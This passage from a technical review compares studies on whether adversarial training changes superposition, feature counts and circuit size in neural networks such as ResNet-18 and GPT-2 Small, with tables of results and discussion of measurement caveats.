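The researchers adversarially trained networks of several kinds and sizes to classify digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. When small networks had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it cut the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. The effect also depended on the network's capacity. On digits, single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features even on easy tasks, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their features while deep layers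 gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gains in the deep layers disappeared.

The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes a network with spare capacity add features that help it resist attacks, and makes a network without spare capacity lose features. The broad trends support this, but some results don't fit. With three classes, weak adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Some networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three. The researchers report these exceptions but have no explanation for them.

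### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

The studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found.

| Study | Networks | Measure of superposition | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy models | Squared weights per dimension | Less superposition |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | Less superposition |
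| Elimadi | Toy models | Squared weights per dimension | Less superposition |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Effective number of autoencoder features | More or less, depending on task and capacity |

The two measures for real networks can move in opposite directions. One network might have 1,000 features, of which 5 are active on any picture, while another has 500, of which 20 are active. An autoencoder limited to 8 entries at a time can describe the first network's activity well and the second's badly. The first network would then have a lower reconstruction error, which would suggest less superposition, although it has twice as many features. If adversarial training gave a network more features but made fewer of them active on each picture, both studies could be right.

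The effective number can also rise without any new overlap. If the four features in the earlier example went from unequal to equal use, $F$ would rise from 2.6 to 4, although the network had gained no features and moved none of their directions. A network with spare room can also add features without making them overlap. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 100 effective features to 200, $\psi$ would rise from 0.20 to 0.39, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as beginning only above 1. They report the effects of adversarial training relative to each network's count before it, so a doubling does not show that features came to interfere more. The gains on easy tasks are therefore compatible with the idea that interference makes networks vulnerable, but they contradict the simpler claim that robust networks must have fewer features.

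Task difficulty may also explain part of the disagreement. The toy models had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has ten. Adversarial training should reduce the number of features when capacity is that tight, according to Bereska and colleagues' account, and Gorton and Lewis reported a change in that direction. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the difference comes from the measures and how much from the tasks. For now, Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this link is in deep networks generally.

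### Building a classifier on separated features

Gorton and Lewis lacked a way to reduce superposition in a real network and then measure its robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Beyond Interpretability* by giving classifiers features that each had roughly one meaning. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features. For comparison, they trained linear classifiers on a sparse autoencoder's version of those features and on features from a network whose outputs could not be negative, a constraint that makes most of them zero.

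| Features given to the classifier | All training labels correct | 90% of labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 48.1% |

The classifiers were about equally accurate with correct labels, so the separated features weren't better in general. Both kinds of separated features also gave higher accuracy when the researchers added noise to the test pictures, and the advantage grew with the noise. Changing the internal representation therefore improved robustness to distribution shift without adversarial training, which is the kind of evidence that would support the simplification view.

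It doesn't settle the question about attacks, because wrong training labels are a different problem from altered inputs, and random noise rarely exposes a network's worst weakness. The autoencoder also leaves the underlying network unchanged, so an attacker can still exploit any fragility there, and the autoencoder may add some of its own. Elimadi cites experiments in which small changes to a language model's input altered the autoencoder's features but hardly changed the activity those features were supposed to describe.

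### Whether fewer features make a simpler mechanism

Even if robust networks use fewer features, the mechanism that combines them could be as complicated as in ordinary networks. Elimadi examined the features and the mechanism in the ordinary and robust copies of GPT-2 Small, using the task of working out which of two people receives something.

Elimadi fitted sparse autoencoders with 12,288 features to the same layer of each copy and counted the features that became active at the relevant words. The ordinary model had 1,612 and the robust model 1,196, or 26% fewer. In the ordinary model, 343 features accounted for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer, compared with 276 in the robust one. The order was the same for autoencoders trained from three random starts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?: Lexical Identity Confounds Superposition Metrics* (2026) warns that the particular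 words in a text can distort such measurements. Elimadi gave both models the same sentences, which should limit that problem.

The autoencoder also reconstructed the robust model's activity with about 2.7% less error. But that activity was concentrated in fewer directions, according to a measure that needs no autoencoder. Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction result left open this alternative explanation, so at least in this language model, lower reconstruction error need not mean that features overlap less.

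A feature count can also mislead when one model is worse at the task. In a second task, the models had to complete a range of years with a later year. The robust model used 36% fewer features, but it was also clearly worse at the task, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67 for the other model. It may have lacked some of the features needed to do the task well.

The robust model's circuit was smaller only when Elimadi required a close match to the behaviour. At a 90% match, it had 1,000 connections, compared with 4,000 in the other model's circuit. Such comparisons depend heavily on how close a match is required.

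| Connections kept, of 32,491 | Behaviour reproduced, ordinary model | Behaviour reproduced, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 connections, the two models are only four percentage points apart. The ordinary model needs four times as many connections to reach 90% because its curve is almost flat there, and with a threshold of 87% the two would have tied. The difference at 95% is more convincing. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 connections, while the ordinary model is still at 91% with 8,000. The robust model dips to 92% at 4,000, though, before recovering.

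One interpretation is that a few hundred connections produce most of the ordinary model's behaviour, and thousands of others each contribute a little. Adversarial training seems to remove many of these small contributions and slightly increase the number of connections that produce most of the behaviour. The ordinary model might then be easier to study for someone who wants a rough account of the behaviour, while the robust model would suit someone who needs a nearly complete one.

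The search method could also favour the robust model. It ranks connections by using gradients to estimate the effect of changing each one. Adversarial training tends to make a model smoother, so gradients predict the effects of larger changes more accurately. The search might therefore find a smaller circuit in the robust model because its ranking is more accurate there, even if the smallest possible circuits in both models were the same size. Changing each connection and measuring the effect directly would help separate the two explanations, but it would take far more computation.

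The two copies performed equally well on only one task, and a circuit of 1,000 connections is too large for anyone to follow by hand. To test whether the robust model is easier to understand, researchers could show people the labelled features and strongest connections from each copy, then ask them to predict which name that copy would choose in new sentences, including some it gets wrong.
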